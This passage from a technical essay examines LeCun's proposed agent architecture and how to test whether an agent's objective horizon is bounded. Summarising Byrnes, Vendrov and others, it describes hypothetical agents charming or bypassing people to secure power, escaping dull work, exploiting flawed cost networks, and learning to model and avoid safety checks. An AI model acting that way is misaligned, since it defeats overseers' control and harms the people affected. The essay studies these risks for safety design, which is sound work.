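Taken literally, his formula gives later costs more weight than immediate ones, because it adds the critic's estimate at every predicted step. Suppose the planner searches five steps and the critic predicts the discounted sum of all later costs, with γ = 0.99. A cost of 1 at step 20 then appears in all five estimates and raises the score by about 4.2, while a cost of 1 at step 1 raises it by 1. A builder would probably add the critic's estimate only at the last step, as in TD-MPC2.

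The planning diagrams in the 2024 slides show a task cost and guardrails but no critic, although the module diagram still includes one. A builder could make a short-horizon agent from these parts by leaving out the critic and choosing goals that the agent can reach within a set time. LeCun does not suggest this. He expects safety to come from what the cost contains, and he sets no limit on how far into the future the cost applies.

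### The case for control by design

LeCun starts by arguing that large language models are less likely to be correct the longer their answers get, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 1% and n = 100, that is 37%. The formula holds only if the model never recovers from a mistake, so it does not apply to a system that checks and revises its work.

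LeCun wants systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning changes how often a model behaves badly, whereas his agent in Mode-2 would act only after finding a plan with a low total cost, including the guardrails. In the 2022 paper he also argues that writing an objective is easier than programming each behaviour, and more robust because the agent can find new ways to meet the objective when conditions change.

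This helps a builder because the guardrails are separate terms whose values anyone can read for each plan. But because the terms are summed, a guardrail penalty of 50 for entering a restricted area doesn't stop a plan that lowers the other terms by 60, whereas an MPC constraint rules out every plan that breaks it. Guardrails also aren't evaluated in Mode-1, where the policy has only learned to imitate plans that satisfied them. Like the quadcopter network without its run-time check, such a policy can enter states that the planner would have avoided.

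LeCun's confidence has not weakened. Forlini's October 2026 Fortune interview with him is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

### Byrnes: nobody knows how to write the intrinsic cost

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how such an agent would work. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he argues that the agent's safety depends on its intrinsic cost, which LeCun describes in a few sentences and without code. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would give strong reason to expect a highly capable agent to be controllable or kind.

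Some of the suggested drives would undermine human control of the agent. If a robot's objective penalizes a low battery, and it predicts that people might refuse to recharge it, it has a reason to charm them or to find a way to recharge itself without permission. A penalty for pain gives it a reason to make sure nobody can hurt it. A curiosity term gives it a reason to escape dull work. Byrnes argues that deleting these terms would not be enough, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also make resources and control valuable. He also does not think treating the agent well would make it kind. He compares the agent to a sociopath, who may cooperate only while it is in his interest.

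This part of the critique assumes the agent has a long-horizon objective. Securing a power supply takes effort now and brings benefits over many later charges, and a bounded objective is supposed to discourage this kind of early sacrifice for later gain. An agent whose objective ended after an hour would still seek a charge when its battery ran low, but it would have no reason to arrange next month's supply.

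Byrnes's other objection, which applies at any horizon, concerns the kinder drives on LeCun's list, such as one that lowers the cost when people nearby are happy. LeCun doesn't explain how a program would recognize happiness, so Byrnes sketches one possible method. People rate frames from the robot's camera on a scale of 1 to 10 for questions such as whether someone nearby feels joy or is praising the robot. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. The agent could get a very high score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, because they would look happy and thank it.

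In this design, the frozen network must rate situations unlike any that people labelled, and the critic must predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. The planner makes both generalization problems adversarial, because a search for low cost will also find states and plans that the networks wrongly rate as good. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent gets a good score from watching films of happy people, starts editing its own films, and discovers a visual texture that raises the score much further. In another, the agent can invent new technology, which gives it many strange plans to choose from, and it favours one whose cost the critic badly underestimates. This is model exploitation directed at the cost, and a planner that looks only one step ahead could do it too.

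A designer might penalize plans that look unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the obvious versions to prevent the agent from learning or inventing anything new. TD-MPC2's penalty for disagreement between its value networks involved a mild form of the same trade-off.

A commenter on the essay objected that the intrinsic cost would take latent states as input instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that both problems would remain, though the first might become less severe, and that people might find latent states much harder to label. He also noticed that the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed while the perception module and the world model keep learning, which can change what the latent states mean. If a number that once encoded the distance to the nearest person comes to encode something else, an unchanged guardrail that uses it will measure the wrong thing. Freezing the encoder,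 as Assran and colleagues did for their robot arm, avoids this but also stops perception from improving.

Byrnes wants researchers to solve the problem of the intrinsic cost before they develop the rest of the architecture. Otherwise, he warns, they could end up knowing how to build a capable agent with no regard for people, but not how to build a friendly one.

### Leventov's changes to the design

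Roman Leventov's reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023), mainly adds an *Altruism Controller*, which keeps statistics on how much social and self-interested terms contribute to the cost of plans at each level and in each kind of situation. For example, saving power may normally dominate a plan for an arm movement, while people's happiness should dominate a plan for a day. If self-interested terms weigh unusually heavily in a plan for the day, the controller triggers new planning at a higher level or sends the configurator a request to adjust the actor.

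Builders could compute such statistics, because the intrinsic cost already consists of separate terms. The controller would help when a self-interested drive outweighs a social one, but it would not catch the heroin plan, which gets its excellent score from the social terms. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail or the agent could tamper with it, and he does not claim the modified design would be provably safe.

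Leventov proposes to deal with the generalization problems by adding critic components that judge whether a plan meets human standards in fields such as ethics, psychology and the theory of knowledge. An agent told to make people happy would also need to share our understanding of what happiness is and how to recognize it. He expects this to take a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and he notes that people themselves disagree about these subjects. A commenter replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov's components leave Byrnes's problem largely unsolved, since somebody still has to train them and the planner can exploit their errors.

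### Vendrov's reading for safety work

In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (Vendrov, 2022), Ivan Vendrov takes the design as given and asks which safety work would then matter most. He expects the agent to be easier to interpret than one trained by reinforcement learning alone, because it plans explicitly. If researchers can decode the world model's latent states, they can check a plan for catastrophes before the agent acts on it. However, he adds that a powerful enough agent could learn to model such checks and avoid them. One commenter thought interpretation would be extraordinarily hard for this design and even harder for others.

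Vendrov also expects most safety properties to emerge from the interaction of simple drives with a very capable world model, so designers could not predict them from the parts. He would therefore put more effort into simulation and adversarial testing after training, as makers of self-driving cars do. In his view, much would also depend on how much power operators give the agent, how carefully they check its plans, and how long they let it plan. Limiting planning time would limit the horizon, but each operator would set that limit, and he expects safety measures to become more expensive as agents become more capable. He also doubts that the boundaries between modules would hold if builders trained the modules together, because the world model or the configurator might then start to learn a policy of its own.

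### What LeCun's company has built

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). The company says it aims to build systems that understand the world, remember, reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe" (*Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, The News International, 2026). In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, Financial Express, 2026). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the work would begin with fundamental research and that investors should not expect a product within three months. One early partner is the French digital health company Nabla. AMI had shipped no commercial code when it raised the money (*Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*, Financial Express, 2026), and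 LeCun gave no date for its first world model.

The claims from LeCun and his colleagues since then have mostly concerned world models. In July 2026 Pascale Fung, who leads research and innovation at AMI, argued at a machine-learning conference that JEPA has structural advantages over world models that generate images (Leiphone, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, 2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) more cautiously concluded from preprints by LeCun's circle that current models were still brittle. In a study published on 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed that a small model represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. Cadot (2026) hedges that claim with a "perhaps" in the title *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. Even if the claim holds, it concerns how well a model represents the world, and a good representation can serve a safe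 or a dangerous objective.

AMI may have unpublished work. The table covers only the systems described in the earlier sections, and no single system contains everything in the middle column.

| Module | Closest working version | Not yet built |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and world model | V-JEPA 2, LeWM, H-JEPA | several alternative futures, and one model for all tasks |
| Actor | gradient and sampling planners, WARP-JEPA's fast networks | one actor for many kinds of task |
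| Intrinsic cost | distance to a goal image | built-in drives and guardrail terms |
| Critic | the critics of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, trained on reward | a critic of intrinsic cost in a JEPA agent |
| Short-term memory | none in the JEPA planners | the whole module |
| Configurator | people who choose goals and settings | the whole module |

LeCun called the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal because he could not say how it would learn to divide a complex task into subgoals. H-JEPA now finds subgoals by search, but only for one goal at a time in an environment it has trained on. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) proposes an orchestrator, System M, that would coordinate learning and action, but only as a blueprint.

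None of these agents has an intrinsic cost or guardrails, so no experiment has tested LeCun's claim of safety by design or Byrnes's objection. A team could already run a small test by training a network to recognize a forbidden state from LeWM's latent states, adding its output to the planning cost, and using the simulator to measure the share of plans that score as safe but enter the forbidden state. If that share rose as the planner searched harder, Byrnes's adversarial problem would already be present in a model with 15 million parameters.

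## What happens when the parts are trained together

Vendrov doubted that the boundaries between LeCun's modules would hold if builders trained the modules together. Whether the boundaries hold depends on what the shared loss measures.

Researchers describe both H-JEPA and MuZero as trained "end-to-end", but the term means something different for each. In H-JEPA, training also adjusts the lower encoders to reduce the upper levels' prediction errors, and none of the losses involves reward. Even the inverse-dynamics loss that Zhang and colleagues added for robot videos concerns only actions. In MuZero, training to reduce errors in predicted reward and value adjusts the same network that predicts the results of actions, which mixes the objective into the world model. Joint training on prediction alone avoids this mixing, but it still shapes the latent distances that the planner later minimizes.

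### Why accurate models can plan badly

Builders let reward into the model because better prediction does not always give better control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem. Training picks the model parameters θ that maximize

Σᵢ log p_θ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ),

the log-likelihood of the recorded next states sᵢ′, while the planner picks the actions with the highest predicted reward. Progress on the first need not help with the second.

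In a comparison of 1,000 models of cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal, models with a higher likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward. There was no clear relation between likelihood and reward on data spread over the whole range of possible situations.

They also deliberately damaged a cartpole model that had earned a reward of 176, searching for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly, so a test of average prediction accuracy would have ranked the damaged model higher. The planned actions looked much the same except at one moment, where a small change in the model had a large effect on control.

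Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Models trained only on points very close to the path did worse, because the controller strayed from it and the model could not predict what happened once it did.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) goes further and gives the model and the policy a single objective, a lower bound on expected return. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from predicted ones, the model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predicted transitions don't look real. The algorithm, which follows the theory only loosely, matched earlier methods and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

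*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys such remedies and still calls the best way to train the model an unresolved question. Fitting the model closely to one task also has a drawback. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), builders can often tolerate a model that is accurate only for the agent's current behaviour, but not when the environment changes.

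### Models that are right only about value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make a principle of training the model for its use. Planning methods that rely on values repeatedly compute the *Bellman update*

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)],

where the policy π supplies the action a, the model supplies the next state s′, and v is some estimate of value. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every combination of the two. A planner that uses only those policies and functions cannot tell the models apart.

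Suppose an action always leads to a state worth 5. A model that predicts a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability, gives the same update, although it never predicts the real next state. The model stops being equivalent to the real environment if the set also contains a function that is 1 in the real next state and 0 everywhere else.

Larger sets of policies and functions therefore leave fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. Grimm and colleagues bounded the size of the remaining set for an environment with S states, A actions and known rewards. With m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of equivalent models has at most S(SA − mk) dimensions. For 100 states and 5 actions, the set of all possible models has 49,500 dimensions. Five policies and ten functions lower the limit only to 45,000, so a model can be perfect for planning with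 those ten functions and still be wrong about almost everything else.

This freedom helps a small network. Grimm and colleagues prove that the most likely model in a limited class may not be value equivalent even when another model in the class is. But the freedom is dangerous for a builder who wants the world model to predict beyond the objective's horizon. If an irrigation controller's value function covers only this season's water, a full well and a well that will run dry in ten years can have the same value. A value-equivalent model may treat them as one state, and a check that uses the model to predict ten years ahead would then give no warning.

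### MuZero's three losses

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) suggest that the usual separation of representation, model and planner may be a weakness, because it stops the agent from tuning its model for planning. Their agent, MuZero, has an encoder that turns past observations into a latent state. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action and outputs a reward rᵏ and the next latent state, where k counts the steps since the last real observation. A third network computes a policy pᵏ and a value vᵏ from each latent state.

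During training, the program encodes one recorded situation, runs the dynamics network through the next five recorded actions, and minimizes

Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²,

with k running from 0 to 5. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The other three compare each prediction with a target:

- The reward target u is the reward the agent actually received.
- The policy target π is the share of visits that the tree search gave to each action.
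- The value target is zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ, which adds n real rewards to the search's own estimate ν of everything later. In board games it is simply the final result, and the reward loss drops out.

The transition model has no explicit target of its own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, so no loss compares its predicted latent states with anything. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can internally invent whatever rules lead to the most accurate planning.

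The value target also trains the model on long-term results. On Atari video games, five model steps cover a third of a second of play, but the value has an effective horizon of 333 steps, or about 22 seconds, the same number of steps as in DreamerV3. In Go, the horizon extends to the end of the game. The dynamics network therefore learns to preserve whatever helps predict the distant result, and is not directly trained to preserve anything else.

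The method works very well for its purpose. MuZero matched the earlier program AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go, even though only AlphaZero was given the rules. On Atari, MuZero beat the previous best agent in 42 of 57 games.

### Where MuZero's model fails

Training with a loss based on value equivalence does not guarantee a value-equivalent model. Theory gives some reason to hope for one, since *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a variant of MuZero's loss as training towards such a model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on each of Cart Pole and a simplified Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout, then compared the rewards the model predicted for action sequences with the rewards those sequences earned.

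For the agent's own behaviour, errors were close to zero over short stretches and grew steadily up to the five or ten steps used in training. He and colleagues then ranked all possible sequences of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to take them, and found larger errors for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later, so a search with the early model could not reliably have found those policies.

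Next they tested whether the model supports search without the learned policy, which normally guides the search towards promising actions, and without the learned value, which scores its end states. This search worked with the true model. With MuZero's model, it worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two games. Restoring the policy helped, in part because it kept the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

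This seems to conflict with a result from Schrittwieser and colleagues. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, yet it gained as much from searches of up to ten seconds as a program with a perfect model did. But the search still used MuZero's policy and value networks, and MuZero had trained on an enormous number of games. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by enriching the internal representation of the policy and value networks, rather than by helping the search find new plans.

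The missing prediction loss explains only part of the problem. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to predict observations, the model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behaviour did not change qualitatively. The training data still came from the agent's own play, which covers few of the actions it has learned to avoid.

### Which losses reach which model

MuZero is the most extreme of the agents described so far. The table lists the losses whose gradients adjust the encoder and the dynamics network.

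| Agent | Observations or latent states | Reward | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | no | yes, except in board games | yes | yes |
| TD-MPC2 | next latent state | yes | yes | no |
| DreamerV3, 2023 version | observations and next latent state | yes | no | no |
| H-JEPA | next latent state, at every level | no | no | no |

In TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, a prediction loss ties the model to real outcomes, so the reward cannot simply replace those outcomes as the training target. The reward can still influence which outcomes a network of limited size predicts well. DreamerV3's reward loss concerns single steps, whereas TD-MPC2's value loss favours details that matter for total discounted future reward.

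### A wrong model can lengthen the objective

A builder could also train the model directly on the results of planning by passing the task reward's gradient through the planner. Lambert and colleagues note that this would in theory remove the mismatch, but existing versions have been hard to scale. For an agent with a bounded objective, this training could do harm beyond making the model inaccurate.

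With an accurate model, the maintenance agent that searches three days ahead without a terminal value runs its machine until it breaks down on day 5, and earns 10. If the builder then trains the model to raise the total over all five days, a model that wrongly predicts that the machine will break down at the end of day 3 does better than the accurate one. With the wrong model, plans score exactly as they did with the terminal value of −40, so the agent services the machine and earns 40.

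The cost function still covers three days, and the planner still finds the plan that scores best on it. Yet the agent now acts to prevent something on day 5, because an error in the model has the same effect as a terminal value. Anyone who checked the model's predictions of breakdowns would notice an error this crude. Lambert and colleagues' damaged cartpole model suggests that subtler errors could go unnoticed. Lambert and colleagues optimized for less reward, but the same kind of search could optimize for reward beyond the written horizon.

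### Selection by an outer loop

Gradients are not the only way for later reward to influence a short-sighted agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that choosing among trained agents can have the same effect. In their test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
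| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore always defect. An agent that defects with probability p at every step has an average reward of −p/2, so a far-sighted agent would never defect.

With ordinary training and γ = 0, the agents learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. The method ranks agents only by their reward on the last step before each replacement. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though γ and the rewards had not changed. They did so more often when replacements were frequent.

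Population-based training can lead agents to cooperate for two reasons. First, its outer loop operates over a longer time than the agents' own learning. Second, an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its present reward, so the outer loop copies it. This second cause operates even when agents are replaced after every step. To separate the two causes, the experimenters replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used gradients to maximize reward summed over one or more steps. Agents then cooperated only when the sum covered more than one step.

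They also found the correlation effect without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward from each action, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even with γ = 0. It repeats its preferred action at least 90% of the time, so its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from steps that followed cooperation. However, this failure occurred only with a hand-made first memory and a fixed starting state. Without them, the agent always learned to defect.

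Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the agents through copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates then leaves the benefit to the next agent in that copy, so it gains no advantage in the ranking. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, and Q-learning passed in every run. But with ten agents and replacement after every step, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

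Swapping worked less well in a simulated news service, where showing an article increases users' interest in its topic and affects how often they return. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. This increase appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and swapping did not reduce it. As the users in each copy of the environment become different, an agent that suits one copy may not suit the next, so swapping needs environments that stay similar.

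Engineers can run an outer loop in their ordinary work without calling it one. If a team tries fifty versions of a one-season irrigation controller and keeps the one with the best ten-year record, that selection favours any version whose quirks happen to conserve well water. That effect is welcome, but the selection would also favour a version that gained later advantages by means nobody wanted. To keep the horizon at one season, the team would have to compare versions on one season's results and restore the wells between trials.

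### Look-ahead without a planner

An agent built without a planner may still plan. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, using puzzles that it solves without search but a weaker network does not. The researchers replaced the network's internal activity for one square at a time and found that squares belonging to later moves in the best line had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. Some parts of the network carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. When a position had a single best line, a simple probe could identify the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy.

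Leela's network learned from the results of tree search, so it had a planner to imitate. But in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found planning in a Sokoban agent that learned from reward alone, with no world model or search procedure. Probes of the agent's internal states predicted, for individual squares, the direction in which it would later push a box. When the team altered these states, the agent followed the altered plan. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, and it began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as the internal plans appeared.

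Both studies show that a builder cannot assume a policy has no planning horizon just because it has no planning code. However, both used cases that favour planning. Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that require foresight, and the Sokoban network processes each image several times in a loop, which suits step-by-step search. Neither study examined a network trained on a bounded objective, so they do not show that such a network would acquire longer aims.

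### When competence requires a world model

Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove something more general in *General Agents Contain World Models*, published in 2025. They consider an agent that accepts many different goals in an environment with finitely many states, where every state is reachable from every other. A goal may require up to n subgoals in sequence. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The theorem states that anyone can then recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. For a true probability P, the error of the recovered value P̂ is at most

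√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The recovery works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose it has to take an action n times from the same state, and must decide in advance whether a certain outcome will follow at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely one. If n is 100 and its choice switches when k is about 30, the outcome has a probability of about 0.3. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound on the error is about 0.07. The recovered model is more accurate when the goals are longer and the agent fails less often.

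By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent competent only at one-step goals place no useful limits on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. An agent that has to reach a state in one step picks the action most likely to get it there, so it makes the same choice whether two actions have a 90% and a 50% chance of success or a 51% and a 50% chance.

The contrast supports part of the idea behind myopic agents, since an agent can do well at short-horizon tasks without learning how the world works. But a myopic agent can still have a world model. A one-step planner built on LeWM has one by construction, even if nobody could reconstruct it from the agent's choices. The positive theorem requires near-optimal success on every goal up to length n, so it does not apply to a network that can only play chess.

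The result means that reward training cannot produce a broadly capable long-range agent without also producing a world model somewhere. A builder can either put that model in a module that people can test or leave it spread through the policy's weights.

### Which separations survive

| Kind of training | Is the model independent of the objective? | Does the written objective still set the horizon? |
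|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, with the cost added later | yes, apart from the choice of recordings | yes |
| All levels together, on prediction only | yes, apart from the choice of recordings | yes, if the cost does not estimate the journey beyond the search |
| Prediction together with reward or value | partly | yes, with the value counted as part of the objective |
| Reward, value and policy only | no | yes, with the value counted as part of the objective |
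| Long-run reward passed through the planner into the model | no | not reliably |
| Choice among agents by long-run results | not reliably | not reliably |

The third and fourth rows assume that training reaches the intended solution, which the Q-learning runs with γ = 0 did not always do.

A builder who needs a learned reward can still train the reward predictor on the world model's latent states and block its gradient from reaching the model. This gives up some of the control performance that made joint training attractive. Another option is to let reward shape the planner's model and train a second model on prediction alone to check plans over the long run. The second model needs extra computation and recordings of the failures it is meant to predict. It must also stay out of any outer loop that rewards the agent for passing the check, or selection will favour second models that miss the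 damage.

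## Testing whether an agent's objective really is bounded

A critic, an imitated policy or a choice among trained versions can lengthen an agent's objective horizon even when the written cost function stays the same. A builder who claims that the horizon is limited therefore has to test the whole agent as well as read its cost function. The example is again the maintenance agent that searches three days ahead, with a claimed limit of three days.

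### List every route

The builder starts by listing every way in which a later outcome could affect a present choice.

| Route | Where to look | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Long search or long strides | planner settings, converted to time | moving the payoff, editing the forecast |
| Check that vetoes plans for long-run damage | code that runs after the search | moving the payoff, editing the forecast |
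| Terminal value, or distance that covers the remaining journey | the planner's score | moving the payoff, removing the value |
| Policy that proposes or replaces plans | its training target | moving the payoff |
| World model trained on long-run reward | its training loss | moving the payoff, checking predictions inside the limit |
| Choice among versions by long-run results | the team's own records | moving the payoff |

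The builder can use the list to decide what to vary later. The list isn't enough to establish how much a route matters or to rule out missing routes, especially in a network that may have learned to look ahead without planning code.

*Causal influence diagrams* make the list easier to check. They have a node for the agent's decision, a node for its score and nodes for the other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used them to work out what an agent that makes a single decision may have an incentive to observe or control. *Agent Incentives* (2021) says an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing it is a means to a better score. An agent can have this incentive only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable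 to the score. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) notes that an agent can't gain by changing a variable if no path leads from it to the score.

On day 2, the three-day agent without a terminal value has this diagram:

- service or run → earnings on days 2 to 4 → score
- service or run → condition of the machine after day 4 → breakdown on day 5

No arrow leads from the condition or the breakdown to the score, so the agent has no incentive to influence either. A terminal value adds the path *condition → estimated value → score*, which gives the agent a reason to service the machine. There is still no path through the breakdown, because the planner scores an estimate made before it happens. A tester who looked only for a path through day 5 would wrongly pass this agent. For every estimate in a diagram, the tester also has to find out what the model producing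 it learned to predict.

The arrows in the diagram have to follow the real causal structure. *Agent Incentives* gives two diagrams that imply the same probabilities as each other whatever the agent does, but only one shows the incentives correctly. The builder of a planner can read most of the arrows from its code. With a trained policy, the diagram describes the objective used in training, but the policy may have learned a different one.

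### Cut a route on purpose

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to remove incentives. They call part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily write a reward for it and deliberate manipulation of it could do harm. Their *path-specific objective* scores an action a by

U(a, Z_ā),

the return that a would bring if the delicate part Z developed as it would under a default action ā.

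In their example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent does this. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

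A builder could treat the machine's condition after day 4 as delicate and give every plan the same terminal value, −40, which is the value for a machine that the agent kept running. The agent then runs the machine until it breaks. The method removes the agent's reason to influence later events, but its actions still influence them. In a simulated recommender system, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt slowed the change in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations changed those interests somewhat. U(a, Z_ā) is also difficult to estimate outside a simulator. For effects that run over more than one step, experiments can't identify it without further assumptions.

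### Move the payoff

The most direct test is to move a payoff across the claimed limit. In the maintenance example, a service still helps only on day 1 or day 2, but the breakdown now comes at the end of day D. The breakdown leads to a single repair bill, and the machine then keeps running. On day 2, the last day when a service helps, the three-day search covers days 2 to 4. The agent should therefore service the machine if D is 3 or 4 and keep running it if D is 5 or more.

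| Agent | Bill of 40, day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 30 | Bill of 4,000, day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal value | service | service | run | run | run |
| Exact terminal value, no discounting | service | service | service | service | service |
| Exact terminal value, γ = 0.9 | service | service | service | run | service |

The larger bill helps distinguish an agent with a cut-off from one that discounts. On day 2, the agent with γ = 0.9 compares the 10 it would give up with a discounted bill of 40 × 0.9ᴰ⁻². It stops servicing the machine when D reaches 16, which looks like a two-week limit. With a bill of 4,000, it services the machine for any D up to 58. In a bounded agent, the size of the bill doesn't change the D at which the choice switches.

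The closest published precedent is the work of Krueger and colleagues, whose prisoner's dilemma also offered a supposedly myopic agent a later gain for a present sacrifice. They built a similar test for systems that only make predictions. The system has to guess two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so its best guess for each is zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. Systems trained in the ordinary way passed, but those trained with population-based training and many learners often failed.

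Krueger and colleagues made their tests extremely simple because an agent can miss an available gain through limited capacity, too little training or chance. The maintenance agent might likewise ignore a breakdown on day 30 only because its world model doesn't predict one, so the tester should first run the model forward to check that it predicts the breakdown. For a learned policy, the trials also have to include machines unlike those in its training data.

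### Edit the forecast, then remove the value

Moving the breakdown may also change what the agent observes today, since a machine that will last until day 30 probably looks less worn. The next test keeps the observation fixed and edits only the world model's predictions after day 4. In one run the model predicts a breakdown on day 5, in another a bill of 4,000, and in a third no breakdown. The action should be the same each time. If the planner uses sampling, every run should use the same random draws, or the action may vary by chance.

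This test detects any part of the agent that uses those later predictions, such as an upper-level planner, but not a learned terminal value, which takes only the state at the end of the search as input. TD-MPC2 would pass with a claimed limit of three steps because its planner never uses the model to predict a fourth, even though the terminal value makes up most of its objective.

The builder therefore also removes the terminal value, or fixes it at its value under a default plan, and replays the same situations. The share of decisions that change shows how much the terminal value affects the agent's choices there. In the original five-day example, removing it makes the agent stop servicing the machine. If an agent still responds to a breakdown beyond the limit, something other than the terminal value is the cause. A policy may be proposing far-sighted plans, or the world model may wrongly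 predict an early breakdown. Comparing the model's predictions for days 2 to 4 with what happens on those days would reveal the wrong prediction.

A builder can't test a finished policy by removing the value function if the policy no longer uses it. Deleting DreamerV3's critic after training would not change the agent's actions, because the actor has already learned from it. The builder would have to train another actor with a critic that counts reward only up to a fixed end point, and compare the two actors.

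### Estimate the discount factor

An agent's choices can also be used to estimate its discount factor, γ. The agent with γ = 0.9 services the machine to avoid a bill of 40 due on day 15, but not one due on day 16. So 40γ¹³ is at least 10 and 40γ¹⁴ is at most 10, which puts γ between 0.899 and 0.906. This estimate assumes that the bill is worth four days' earnings under the agent's learned reward. If it is worth eight, the same choices put γ between 0.852 and 0.862.

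In general the ambiguity is much worse. Ngo's construction, which turns approval of actions into an ordinary reward, works for any score that ranks actions as the agent does and for whatever γ the tester cares to assume. With γ = 0 the reward is just that score, so the choices of an agent that plans a century ahead also fit a myopic agent with a suitable reward at each step. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) likewise finds that behaviour determines the reward only up to an arbitrary value function. (*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward from behaviour.)

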